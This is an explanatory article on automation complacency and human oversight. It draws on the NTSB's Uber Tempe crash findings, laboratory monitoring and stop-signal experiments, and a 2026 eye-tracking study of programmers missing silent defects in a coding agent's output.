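Investigators used the camera facing the operator to measure where she looked over nearly 39 minutes on public roads. The car was moving for 31.5 of those minutes, and she spent 34% of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest downward look lasted 26.5 seconds, on an earlier lap along the stretch of road where the crash later happened. In the last three minutes or so she looked down 23 times. Seven of those glances lasted at least 3 seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds.

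The gaze record does not show what the operator was looking at, because the bottom of the console was outside the camera's view. She told investigators she had been using the tablet, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at the time. Records from a video service showed that her account had been streaming a television show for the whole trip.

The NTSB describes her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. But the streaming began before the car reached a public road, so her attention did not simply fade during the drive. If complacency explains her behaviour, it must have developed on earlier trips. Watching was her main task and she had explicit instructions on how to do it, unlike someone who checks on an AI agent between paragraphs of a report.

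The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the car. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB does not assign legal blame. The criminal case ended in July 2023, when the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

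Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log events. It then gave both jobs to one person, who sometimes had to look at the tablet instead of the road. Supervisors could check for distraction by watching the video of each operator, but rarely did unless someone reported a violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks caught 18 operators using phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed the Tempe operator's videos before the crash, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

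### What a gaze alarm can do

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and limited the cars to 25 mph. It also installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds. The system sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video.

A gaze alarm can sound during a silent failure, when the driving software has detected no danger, because the alarm does not need to detect the hazard itself. The chime may end a long glance away from the road, and the report of that glance may discourage the driver from looking away for that long again.

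The operator's glances show roughly how much the threshold matters. With a 3-second threshold and no change in her behaviour, the chime would have sounded during seven glances in about the last three minutes and stayed silent during the other 16. The supervisor might then have had a reason to call her before she reached Herzberg. During the final glance, the chime would have sounded about 3 seconds before impact, which is earlier than Volvo's warning but still leaves less than 2 seconds to respond.

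An operator could also learn to look up just before the chime and then go back to the phone. That would shorten each glance at the phone but might not reduce the total time spent looking away. Shorter glances would still help with a hazard that leaves a few seconds to respond, if the operator looks at the road long enough to recognise it.

The NTSB concludes that the second operator and the gaze monitoring begin to address the problem, but it gives no figures on whether the chime shortened glances away from the road or helped operators notice hazards. A driver can face the road and still miss a hazard, so the chime could do the first without the second. An experiment could test the two effects separately by exposing drivers with and without the chime to a hazard that appears without warning. If the drivers with the chime watched the road longer but braked no sooner, the chime would only be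 keeping their eyes on the road.

### An aircraft that is more careful when nobody is watching

Automation can also change its own behavior in response to a person's gaze. *Attention-Tunable Safety Barriers for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Specialized Aviation Missions* (Jimenez Cortes, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this with 21 people in an aircraft simulator. An autopilot flew a search pattern, and participants could send it to other places on a map. They had to identify 15 or 20 ships and report the hostile ones by radio. The aircraft took damage if it flew into the weapons zone around any hostile ship.

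The automatic pilot kept out of these zones with a control barrier function, a mathematical limit on how quickly a system may approach danger. In simplified form, the limit is

*dh/dt ≥ −αh,*

where h is the safety margin, which reaches zero at the edge of the zone, and α sets how strict the limit is. If h is the distance to the edge and α is 0.1 per second, an aircraft 1,000 metres away may close in at no more than 100 metres per second. At 500 metres, the maximum is 50, and at the edge it is zero. A larger α lets the aircraft fly faster and turn away later.

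In the ordinary version, α stayed at 0.1. In the adaptive version, α rose towards a maximum of 10 while eye-tracking glasses detected the participant looking at the main display, and fell back towards 0.1 when the participant looked away. A third version had no protection against the zones.

Without protection, missions took 229 seconds on average and participants were likely to incur damage, especially with 20 ships. Ordinary and adaptive protection both almost eliminated the damage. Missions averaged 367 seconds with ordinary protection and 241 seconds with adaptive protection, which was not significantly different from the time without protection. Participants rated their workload with adaptive protection as lower than with no protection but higher than with ordinary protection. The few cases of damage with protection occurred when someone changed a ship's destination while it was at the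 edge of a zone at full speed and the software could not find a safe command.

The experiment does not show that following the participant's gaze caused the improvement. The adaptive version allowed a much larger α than the ordinary one, and a fixed α somewhere between 0.1 and 10 might have saved just as much time. Jimenez Cortes and colleagues would need to test this. Their measure of attention is also crude, because it counts someone who stares blankly at the display as attentive and someone who looks at the radio panel to report a ship as inattentive.

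If the published equation measures time in seconds, α takes about 20 seconds to fall from its maximum to its minimum. It would fall only about a quarter of the way during a five-second glance like the last one in Tempe. A car that relied on this method would need to tighten its limits much faster.

Still, the principle addresses a weakness in Uber's design, which delayed braking for a second regardless of where the operator was looking. A version that tracked her gaze could delay braking only while she was watching the road, and otherwise brake immediately.

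### Intervening when nothing is wrong

A supervisor can also make the opposite mistake and step in when the automation is working properly. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), 24 people supervised simulated automated vehicles from a remote control room. Each person did four 15-minute trials, with 3, 5, 7 and 9 vehicles, and watched a video from each vehicle on a shared 50-inch screen. The vehicles regularly stopped, for about 20 seconds on average. Participants had to work out which stopped vehicles were stuck and assign those to another operator.

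The display showed how long each vehicle had been stationary and gave a reason, such as traffic lights. The border of the video was green when a vehicle was moving, amber when it had stopped but would probably continue, and red when it might be stuck. The amber alert normally appeared after 10 seconds. During one vehicle's last stop in each trial, the researchers left out the amber alert, expecting participants to miss more vehicles that needed help.

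Instead, participants intervened more often without the alert, both at stops designed to prompt an intervention (p = 0.004) and at stops they should have ignored (p = 0.002).

Bogg and Birrell suggest that people feel an urge to act when something is unresolved, and that the alert reassured participants that the vehicle had registered the stop. In line with this, longer stops were much more likely to lead to an intervention (a correlation of 0.83). Passenger pick-ups and drop-offs, which lasted 45 seconds on average, accounted for 54% of all needless interventions. One participant described starting to doubt whether a stop was deliberate as time passed without new information.

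Besides removing reassurance, the missing alert may have looked like a fault. Participants had learned that the border turns amber when a vehicle is stationary and that green means it is not, but the border stayed green while the timer kept running. Andersson and Othman (2026), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, found a similar effect among 33 people who supervised a simulated ground vehicle with a drone flying ahead of it. They were more likely to take manual control when the drone's information conflicted with the vehicle's sensors, although they did not take significantly longer to decide. The result from the remote-operation study may therefore not apply to a display that never had an alert.

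The vehicles in that study had already stopped, so a needless intervention wasted another operator's time. The researchers did not measure the lost time, but it could add up. Stops designed to prompt an intervention came about once every 10 minutes per vehicle, or every 67 seconds with nine vehicles. An operator dealing with a vehicle that is only letting out a passenger may not be free when another gets stuck.

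Stopping a moving vehicle unexpectedly can also cause a rear-end collision. Other vehicles rear-ended Uber's test cars in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated mode, though NTSB does not say how many of these followed hard braking. Too much caution can also slow the work, as in the aircraft study, where it added 138 seconds per mission.

How readily a supervisor should intervene depends on the harm done by needless stops and by missed errors. Let p be the probability that something is wrong, C the loss from a needless stop and H the harm that a timely stop would prevent. Stopping is worthwhile when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, or when p is greater than C/(C + H). If a needless stop wastes 2 minutes and a missed error takes 2 hours to repair, the supervisor should stop the system whenever the chance of an error exceeds about 1.6%. Stopping this often could be sensible even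 if most of the stops were needless. The remote operators faced no stated penalty for a needless intervention, so their willingness to intervene may have been reasonable too.

Bogg and Birrell recommend that a vehicle send a confirmation when it is working as expected and no message when it is unsure. This would work only if the vehicle's assessment were reliable. In Tempe, the software still had a valid plan for steering around Herzberg 1.5 seconds before impact, so a display that followed this rule could have shown the operator a confirmation at that point.

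## Laboratory tests of monitoring and stopping alongside other tasks

The Tempe crash was a single event with one operator, so it cannot show whether she would have looked up sooner if the car had failed more often on earlier trips. In a laboratory, researchers can change one condition at a time, such as how often the system fails, and count how many failures people catch.

### Two tasks by hand and one to supervise

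The best-known experiment on automation complacency comes from Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), which tested 40 people on a simple flight simulation in two experiments. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described what appears to be the first experiment, with 24 adults aged 19 to 43.

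Each person had three tasks, in separate windows on a 14-inch monitor. In one window they used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre. In another they kept two fuel tanks at a set level by switching pumps on and off, while flow rates varied and a pump occasionally stopped working for a minute. The third window had four meters for temperature and pressure, with pointers that constantly moved a little around the middle of the scale. Occasionally a pointer began to move around a different point, which counted as a malfunction.

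People did the first two tasks by hand, while automation monitored the meters. When it detected a malfunction, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within 4 seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light wrongly stayed on, and the person had to spot the shifted pointer and press the key for that meter. If nobody did so within 10 seconds of the fault starting, it disappeared. In AI-agent terms, the missed malfunctions were silent failures that the person had 10 seconds to catch.

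There were 16 malfunctions in every 10-minute block, at unpredictable moments. The groups differed in how many of them the automation caught.

| Group | Caught by the automation, per block | Left for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 14 (87.5%) | 2 |
| Constant, low reliability | 9 (56.25%) | 7 |
| Variable reliability | 9 and 14 in alternate blocks | 7 and 2 in alternate blocks |

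Participants completed four sessions of three blocks each, and the researchers switched the automation off for the last two blocks. They had told participants to concentrate on the tracking and fuel tasks because the automation would handle the meters, but had also warned them that it was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed. Someone who leaves an agent running in the background is in much the same position.

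The constant and variable groups did not differ significantly in the first 10 minutes, but they did in each of the 11 blocks that followed. After the fourth block, the variable group detected more than 80% of the automation's failures, while the constant group's detection rate stayed low. When the automation stopped working altogether, the constant group improved but never caught up with the variable group. Both groups had detected malfunctions at similar, high rates during manual practice, so the constant group had not simply started out worse at the task.

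Both groups did about equally well at tracking and fuel management, so the variable group did not do better by neglecting its other tasks either. They also responded equally fast to the failures they caught, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because each fault lasted only 10 seconds. A fault that someone would have noticed after 15 seconds counts as a miss and is left out of the average response time.

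People who had only the meters to watch detected failures very efficiently, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. The shifted pointers were therefore not hard to see for someone whose main job was to look at them. Constant reliability impaired detection of failures only when people had other tasks as well.

Parasuraman and colleagues explain the result with premature cognitive commitment, an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer. People form an attitude to a device when they first encounter it, and the attitude hardens if the device keeps behaving the same way. People can therefore settle early on a view of automation that fails at a steady rate, but they have a reason to keep checking it if the rate keeps changing.

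Within the constant group, whether the automation caught 87.5% or 56.25% of the malfunctions made no significant difference, which surprised the researchers. Other research has linked higher reliability with more complacency, and this experiment is not strong evidence against that link, because a real difference could easily go undetected with so little data. Each of the two constant subgroups had only six members if the researchers divided people evenly, and those with the more reliable automation had two failures to catch in each block.

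Even the better automation missed a malfunction every five minutes on average. Few people would keep using an agent that made a silent error that often. Real failures are usually rarer, which gives people less reason to check, so detection could be worse than in the laboratory. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency could limit how well people cope with a total failure even when automation is 99 to 100% reliable, but they did not test such a system in this study. However, a missed fault in the simulation repaired itself and did no harm, so people might check more when they have something to lose.

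The gap between the groups opened within 20 minutes, but the experiment lasted only two hours per person, so it doesn't show what happens over months either. The participants' lack of experience is a smaller concern, because *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. A 1997 review by Parasuraman and Riley lists workload and the consistency of automation among the factors that affect how well people monitor it.

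### Did they look at the meters?

A person can miss a malfunction because they did not look at the meter in time, or because they looked and did not recognise the fault. Both count as misses in the detection rate, so it does not show which one happened.

If people always recognised a fault at first glance, the share of failures they caught would depend on how often they looked. If pressing the key takes 1 second, a glance has to come within the first 9 seconds of a failure. Someone who catches 80% of the failures must then be glancing at the meters about every 11 seconds, and someone who catches 40% (an invented figure) about every 22 seconds. On these assumptions, a steady failure rate makes people look half as often.

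But one glance may not have been enough to notice a fault. The pointers never stood still, so one that had shifted could still look normal at a glance, and the green light would have supported that impression. Someone who expected the automation to be right could look at the meters as often as before and still accept what they saw too quickly. An eye tracker would show how many of the missed faults people had looked at during the 10 seconds. If they had looked at most of them, a display of how far each pointer had moved over the past minute would help more than a reminder to look.

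*From Initial to Situational Automation Trust* compared manual, semi-automated and fully automated driving in an experiment with young men. They were better at telling hazards from harmless events with semi-automation, but they responded to hazards fastest when they drove manually. They also showed more physiological signs of effort with semi-automation, so their slower responses are hard to attribute to boredom or idleness.

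### How to time a stop that leaves nothing to time

A test of whether someone catches a fault within 10 seconds would not detect a delay of a few tenths of a second, which could matter in a car. Psychologists measure the speed of stopping with the stop-signal task. A person sees a go signal, such as a shape on the left or right of a screen, and presses the matching key as fast as possible. On a minority of trials, a stop signal appears shortly after the go signal, and the person has to hold back the key press already under way.

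An experimenter can time the key press when a person fails to stop, but a successful stop produces no key press to time. The standard way around this is the race model, which *Restart errors reaction time of a two-step inhibition process* describes as a horse race. The go signal starts a process that builds up until it triggers the movement, and the stop signal starts a second, independent process. The person presses the key if the go process finishes first and keeps still if the stop process does.

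A small example with invented numbers shows how this yields a stopping time. Over many trials without a stop signal, a person's key presses are spread out like this:

| Time since the go signal | Share of key presses already made |
|---|---|
| 400 ms | 20% |
| 450 ms | 40% |
| 500 ms | 60% |
| 550 ms | 80% |

The experimenter now shows the stop signal 250 milliseconds after the go signal, and the person fails to stop on 40% of such trials. According to the model, the go process won the race on those trials, so they must be the fastest 40% of responses. The table shows that the fastest 40% take up to 450 milliseconds. The stop process must therefore finish at about 450 milliseconds. Since it started only at 250, stopping took 200 milliseconds. In symbols,

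*stop-signal reaction time = T(p) − d,*

where p is the share of failed stops, T(p) is the time by which that share of ordinary key presses has happened, and d is the delay between the two signals.

Suppose the same person later fails to stop on 60% of the trials, with the same delay and the same spread of key-press times. T(p) is now 500 milliseconds, so stopping takes 250 milliseconds, 50 milliseconds longer than before.

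The share of failures alone can mislead, because people who expect a stop signal often press later. If this person makes every key press 50 milliseconds later, the fastest 20% now take up to 450 milliseconds, and only those come before the stop process finishes. Failures fall from 40% to 20% because the person is more cautious, but the estimated stopping time is still 200 milliseconds.

The estimate works only if the stop signal does not affect the go process. Otherwise, the ordinary key presses in the table no longer show how that process would have run. Bissett, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Severe violations of independence in response inhibition tasks*, found that this assumption fails systematically when the stop signal comes very soon after the go signal. *Non-decision time* raises another problem, because the estimate also includes the time the senses and muscles need to pass signals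 along. A slow stopping time may therefore have little to do with self-control. Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues (2019), in *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions*, give 12 recommendations for the task because differences in design and analysis can easily make its results invalid.

### Stopping when an AI usually does it for you

In the usual stop-signal task, the person alone is responsible for stopping. In *Sharing control with a machine impairs human response inhibition* (Bissett, Achyutuni and colleagues, 2025), 40 people shared that responsibility with an automated system that usually stopped for them, as in a partly automated car.

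Patrick Bissett, a psychologist at Stanford University, described the set-up on the podcast Remaining Human. Instead of tapping a key, people pressed a force-sensitive space bar and adjusted the pressure to track something on the screen, much as a driver uses the pedal to hold a speed. When the screen turned red, they had to stop. In part of the experiment, the researchers told them that an AI agent would intervene and stop for them most of the time, but not always. (A key that people hold down also makes stopping easier to observe than a tapped key does, because the force on it drops when they let go.)

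The important trials were those in which the AI was supposed to help but did nothing. The person had the same red screen and space bar as someone working alone, and the only difference was that they expected help. *Shared control impairs cognitive control* (Bissett, Achyutuni and colleagues, 2025) reports that people stopped significantly more slowly on these trials. Bissett said in the interview that nearly every participant showed the effect. His descriptions of its size range from "a whole lot worse" to "somewhat worse".

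The delay is probably small in absolute terms. People usually need a few tenths of a second to stop in tasks like this, so even doubling that time would add far less delay than the Tempe operator did by looking down. At 45 miles per hour, each extra tenth of a second means a car travels about 2 metres further before it starts to brake. That can determine whether the car hits someone who steps into the road just ahead, but it hardly matters for a user who glances at an agent every 30 seconds.

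Still, the result is surprising because the participants had no phone or second task, were looking at the screen, and already had a hand on the control. Bissett says the team designed the experiment to rule out the obvious reasons for a slow response. The stop signal turned the whole screen red, which is about as clear as a visual signal can be. A person can therefore look straight at a stop signal and still respond late because a machine usually acts first.

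This result is consistent with the 1993 experiment, in which people with only one task were unaffected by how reliable the automation was. A person who responded a fifth of a second late would still have corrected a meter well within 10 seconds, so the older experiment could not have detected such a delay. Together, the two experiments suggest that sharing a job with automation slows an attentive person by a fraction of a second and can make a busy person miss the failure altogether.

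Bissett and colleagues interpret the delay as an impairment of people's ability to stop, but some of it could be a choice. If the AI usually stops for you, it is reasonable to wait briefly to see if it will, particularly when stopping late has no penalty. Bissett allows that neglect may play a part. Researchers could test whether people are choosing to wait by paying them for fast stops and varying how often the AI intervenes. If they are, the delay should shrink when they lose money by waiting and grow as the AI becomes more reliable. Money should have less effect on an impairment that people cannot control.

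The effect may not be specific to machines. In *The impact of humanoid robot's presence on human's cognitive control*, Siri, Abubshait and colleagues (2025) note that people also get worse at holding back a movement when they do a joint task beside another person. Their stop-signal experiments used a humanoid robot as the partner instead.

Someone supervising an agent usually has other work as well, and a second task can by itself slow stopping, depending on what the task is. Bissett, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *A dual-task approach to inform the taxonomy of inhibition-related processes*, found that people stopped more slowly when they also had to match shapes or when a cue told them to switch between tasks, but not when they did a flanker task, in which they respond to a symbol in the middle and ignore the ones beside it. It would be useful to know whether the effect of a second task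 adds to the effect of sharing control or multiplies it, since someone who supervises an agent while writing faces both.

People may still be better off with the AI even if they respond more slowly themselves because, as Bissett points out, when the AI does intervene, it often stops much sooner than a person would. Suppose a person alone takes 0.25 seconds to stop. An AI takes 0.1 seconds but acts only 80% of the time, and when it doesn't act, the person takes 0.35 seconds. The average with the AI is 0.15 seconds (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.35), but one stop in five takes 0.1 seconds longer than it would have without the AI. The average is misleading if those are the most dangerous cases, such as hazards that the AI is bad at recognising.

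### Varying the reliability and handing tasks back

The 1993 result suggests an odd remedy for automation: making it less consistent on purpose. This requires making it fail more often some of the time. In the experiment, the variable automation missed 28% of malfunctions on average, more than twice as many as the constant, high-reliability automation. If people caught 80% of those misses, about 5.6% of all malfunctions would go uncorrected. With the more reliable automation, people would have to catch 55% of its misses to do equally well. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people and automation together detected more malfunctions when reliability varied, especially after the automation had stopped working.

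By the same arithmetic, varying the reliability of automation is a bad idea for systems that rarely fail. Automation that is 99% reliable leaves only 1% of malfunctions uncorrected even if nobody is watching. If its reliability alternated between 99% and 56.25%, it would miss about 22% on average, and people who caught 80% of those would still leave 4.5% uncorrected. Variable reliability is therefore more useful as evidence about why people stop checking than as a way to design automation.

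An option with fewer drawbacks is to hand the task back to the person from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* mentions this as a way to prevent complacency and describes the evidence for it as well established. The person does the job by hand for a while, sees how the system behaves, and then returns to supervising, while the automation works as well as before.

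People may do a task badly when they take it back from automation. Parasuraman and colleagues tested this in another experiment with 24 young adults and the same three tasks. Three groups of six each had one task automated (tracking, the meters or the fuel) for 10 minutes, between 10-minute periods in which they did everything by hand. They went through this cycle four times. A fourth group never had automation.

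People tracked the target better and responded faster to the meters while one of the other tasks was automated, but these benefits faded with practice. When they had to do the automated task themselves again, they did it about as well as before, and no worse than the group without automation. With only six people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate loss of skill, and 10 minutes gave people little time to lose any.

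The automated tasks in this experiment also contained small faults. The target sometimes drifted, the automation took longer than usual to correct meter faults, and pumps switched off late. People reported 50% of these deviations in tracking, 40% in the meters and 25% in the fuel task, which was the most complicated and where a pump switching off late changes the fuel level only gradually. They may have noticed more than they reported, because they had to remember the deviations until the end of a block.

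More recent research has examined how a system should hand tasks over. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory report dated November 2025, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested 24 Army aviators on a version of the same multitasking simulation. Software estimated each aviator's workload and could take over tasks to relieve it. In some sessions the aviators decided whether the software took over, and in others it did so without their consent. The researchers also varied the display. The "transparent" version showed what the automation was doing and why, and the "opaque" version did not. Each aviator completed four sessions, one for each combination.

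The transparent display raised workload (p = 0.002), although the researchers had expected it to lower it. Aviators managed their tasks less efficiently and monitored the systems less well than with the opaque display. They were also less able to understand the situation and anticipate what would happen next. A likely reason is that explanations on a screen are one more thing to read. In Wickens's scheme, they use the same visual resources as the tasks that the automation is supposed to ease. Vogl and colleagues recommend showing such information on demand or only in certain phases of a flight.

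Aviators kept a much better understanding of the situation during a handover when they could choose whether to hand over the task than when the handover was forced (p < 0.001). They also trusted the automation more, and their trust matched its performance more closely. Consent with the opaque display was the best combination overall, and a forced handover with the transparent display was the worst.

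These results support letting people decide when automation takes over, but they are not evidence that people will then catch its errors. Aviators who had a choice spent less time watching a task while it was automated, which Vogl and colleagues consider an improvement and call reduced over-monitoring. If the automation works, the time saved is useful, and the change in gaze would count as good calibration. If it fails silently, the same change would count as complacency, because looking less often makes the failure easier to miss.

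To find out which it is, researchers could add the silent failures from the 1993 experiment to the Army simulation and record both gaze and detection. If aviators who chose the handover looked at the automated task less but caught as many failures, they would have been right to look away. If they caught fewer, they would have become comfortable with automation that still needed watching because they had agreed to it.

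## The 2026 gaze study of programmers checking a coding agent

Dissanayake and colleagues studied programmers instead of Army aviators, and recorded both their gaze and the silent failures they missed. Their paper, *Looks Fine to Me*, reports interviews and a laboratory experiment in which 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect.

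Participants worked on one task at a time and had no other work to do while the agent wrote the code, so the results show how well people check an agent when they can give it their full attention. Only the interviews cover users who do something else while the agent works.

### A billing program that ignores refunds

The participants were 19 to 35 years old and knew at least basic Python. Each saw a description of the task, the code, a chat with the agent and a panel for trying out the code on their own examples. When they asked for a change, the agent edited the file directly. Before they could hand in a task, they had to run and pass a set of automatic checks. According to their instructions, the checks covered only basic functions, so a pass did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

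In one task, the agent had to write a program that adds up what each member owes. The program was supposed to add approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds too. If a member paid $40 for a class and got the $40 back, the program would show a total of $40 instead of zero.

The automatic checks still passed. Rerunning the example in the task description would not necessarily expose the fault, and neither would testing a cancelled charge, because ignoring a cancelled charge is correct. To find it, a participant had to think to try a refund or notice the mistake while reading the code.

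Each participant did two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent's code was correct for one task, silently wrong for another, and obviously wrong for the third, where the checks failed and a comment explained the problem. In the billing task, the obviously wrong version returned nothing. The order varied between participants, but each participant had the same order in both rounds. Between rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done.

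### How many defects people caught

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked the agent's work. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do to check it, such as reading the code or running a test. Effective oversight is whether they find the defect and fix it.

Oversight was poor. Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%) with a usable outcome, and the rate depended heavily on the task.

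| What the program had to do | Hidden defect | Resolved | Mean confidence (1 to 5) | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total each member's charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 | 6.1 min |
| Merge duplicate class labels | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different when sorting | 6 of 12 | 3.83 | 10.1 min |
| Build a waiting list | Uses a member's first listed request, even if another has an earlier date | 5 of 11 | 4.27 | 6.4 min |
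| Report the status of each machine | Uses the first listed reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 | 7.9 min |
| List who attended each class | Leaves out members who have already appeared in another class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 | 7.3 min |
| Merge overlapping bookings of a room | Also merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 | 8.7 min |

The overall 39% is therefore an average for these six defects, and could easily have been 20% or 60% with a different set. The defect in the hardest task was a single extra character that changed "less than" to "less than or equal to".

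Dissanayake and colleagues do not report a resolution rate for signalled failures. Participants had to deal with these failures because they could not start the next task until the checks passed, whereas they could hand in code with a silent defect and move on. Comparing 39% with a rate close to 100% would exaggerate the value of a signal, because the experiment doesn't show how many people would fix a signalled failure if they were free to ignore it.

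Better programmers caught more silent defects. The rate was 17% among the six beginners, 39% among the 23 intermediate programmers and 57% among the seven advanced ones. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to the rate.

### Confident misses

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the solution met all the requirements. They gave a 4 or a 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they had failed to resolve a silent defect. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved the defect (4.30 against 4.12 in the first round, and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second), so the ratings were a poor guide to whether they had resolved it.

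A larger experiment had similar results with a different kind of check. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), 86 programmers judged whether assertions, which are statements in a program about what must be true at a given point, were correct. They judged correct assertions with 74% accuracy but incorrect ones with only 49%, and were about equally confident in both cases.

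Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions, and this rating was more useful. The sixteen people who resolved one of their two silent defects and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. Comparing ratings between people was less informative, because someone who generally gives higher ratings does not necessarily check more.

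In 65 of the 71 misses, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory checks. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what these participants typed, tested and asked the agent, and could see where each attempt failed.

| How the participant missed the defect | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as asking the agent to "check" its code | 23 |
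| Tested a specific risk, but not one that exposed the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

More than half of the misses are in the second row. Rerunning the supplied example can only confirm what the checks have already confirmed, but these participants looked busy, and a log that counted their checks would have recorded human oversight. One participant said of the test cases and the pre-merge check, "When both passed, I assumed the solution was correct."

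When people tested something that could expose the defect, they recognised it in 30 of the 35 cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed it in two other cases without such a test, for a total of 28. A tool that listed the requirements the checks had not covered might therefore help more than a general reminder to be careful, although the experiment did not test one.

### Does a failure make people more careful?

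Overall, participants resolved 39% of the silent defects that came before the signalled failure in a round and 40% of those that came after it, even though a visible failure gives users a reason to check the agent's next actions more closely.

But half of the 36 cases in the "before" group are from the second round, when every participant had already dealt with a signalled failure in the first. The comparison therefore cannot show how people behave when they have never seen the agent fail.

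Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at how soon the silent defect followed. When it came in the next task, participants resolved 12 of 24 (50%). When a task with correct code came in between, they resolved 1 of 11 (9%). The difference was just significant in a test that accounted for repeated observations of the same people (p = 0.046). One explanation is that a failure makes people more careful, and a single success makes them relax again.

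The 24 cases come from twelve people and the 11 from only six, so two or three weak programmers in the smaller group could explain much of the gap. The counts are also slightly inconsistent, because the two groups contain 13 resolved defects but 40% of 35 is 14. If the missing one belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles to 2 in 11 and the difference is no longer statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.14).

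The size of the drop is also odd. If the extra care simply wore off, the rate should return to about the 39% seen in the "before" group. For the correct task to explain a fall to 9%, it would have to leave people less careful than they were to begin with. That could happen if a success straight after a failure is especially reassuring, but chance is at least as plausible an explanation. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive and say that larger studies should vary the timing of the warning.

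Results differed more clearly between the rounds. Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). They recognised the defect more often in the second round, though they were no more likely to do additional checks. One participant, who had unknowingly failed a task, suspected from the results that "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly afterwards.

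All participants saw their results, so the study has no comparison group without feedback, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. Still, this kind of feedback may well work better than seeing the agent fail, because it shows people that they missed mistakes, not just that the agent makes them. For people using an agent at work, who don't get such results, the first-round rate of 28% is probably the better guide.

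### What the eyes showed

Participants wore smart glasses that recorded their gaze throughout. Across all 71 silent-defect cases, they moved their eyes less when they resolved the defect than when they missed it. They made 147 fixations a minute compared with 167, and 169 saccades a minute compared with 197. Their saccades were also shorter, at 7.1 degrees of visual angle compared with 8.4.

These results do not necessarily show careful checking. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026), an eye-tracking study of code review, treats short saccades as a sign of detailed reading and long ones as a sign of scanning or skipping. A company could use the figures above to build a warning for programmers whose eyes jump around too much.

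The warning would probably fail, because the pattern did not hold when Dissanayake and colleagues compared the same programmer's gaze across defects. Among the 16 programmers who resolved one defect and missed the other, the rate and length of saccades no longer differed significantly between the two. The difference in fixation rate reversed, as these programmers made 7.4 more fixations a minute when they resolved a defect than when they missed one (p = 0.008).

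Both results can be true at once. In an invented example, two programmers, Ana and Ben, each make 7 more fixations a minute when they resolve a defect than when they miss one. Ana is the better programmer, but she generally makes fewer fixations a minute than Ben.

| | Fixations per minute, defect missed | Fixations per minute, defect resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Ana (misses 1, resolves 3) | 130 | 137 |
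| Ben (misses 3, resolves 1) | 175 | 182 |
| Average over all eight tasks | 164 | 148 |

The average for resolved defects comes mostly from Ana and the average for missed defects mostly from Ben. In the pooled figures, success therefore goes with fewer fixations, although for each person it goes with more. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, give a real example in which people who respond faster than others also tend to be more accurate, but any one person becomes less accurate by hurrying.

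This could easily have happened in the experiment. If 16 people resolved exactly one of two defects, the totals imply that six others resolved both, 13 missed both, and one, who has an outcome for only one silent defect, missed it. Those 20 people supplied 39 of the 71 cases, and each appears on only one side of the pooled comparison. Any lasting difference in eye movements between the six who resolved their defects and the 14 who missed theirs therefore looks like a difference between good and bad checking.

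Differences between the tasks can distort the averages too, since people look differently depending on what they are trying to find out. In one experiment in *Oculomotor routines for perceptual judgments* (Aizenman, Gegenfurtner and Goettker, 2024), people looked towards the top of an object to judge its height and nearer the centre to judge its width. In a second experiment, they judged about equally well when they had to look at fixed points, so they didn't need their usual way of looking to judge well.

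The reversal isn't firm evidence that more fixations mean better checking either. After Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for the time spent on the task, its position and the round, the odds ratio for fixation rate was 1.67, with a 95% interval from 0.87 to 3.22. The interval includes 1, so the data are compatible with no relation. They conclude that general eye movements alone are not a reliable marker of effective oversight. Heart and breathing measures from a watch did no better.

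### Can an eye tracker detect inattention?

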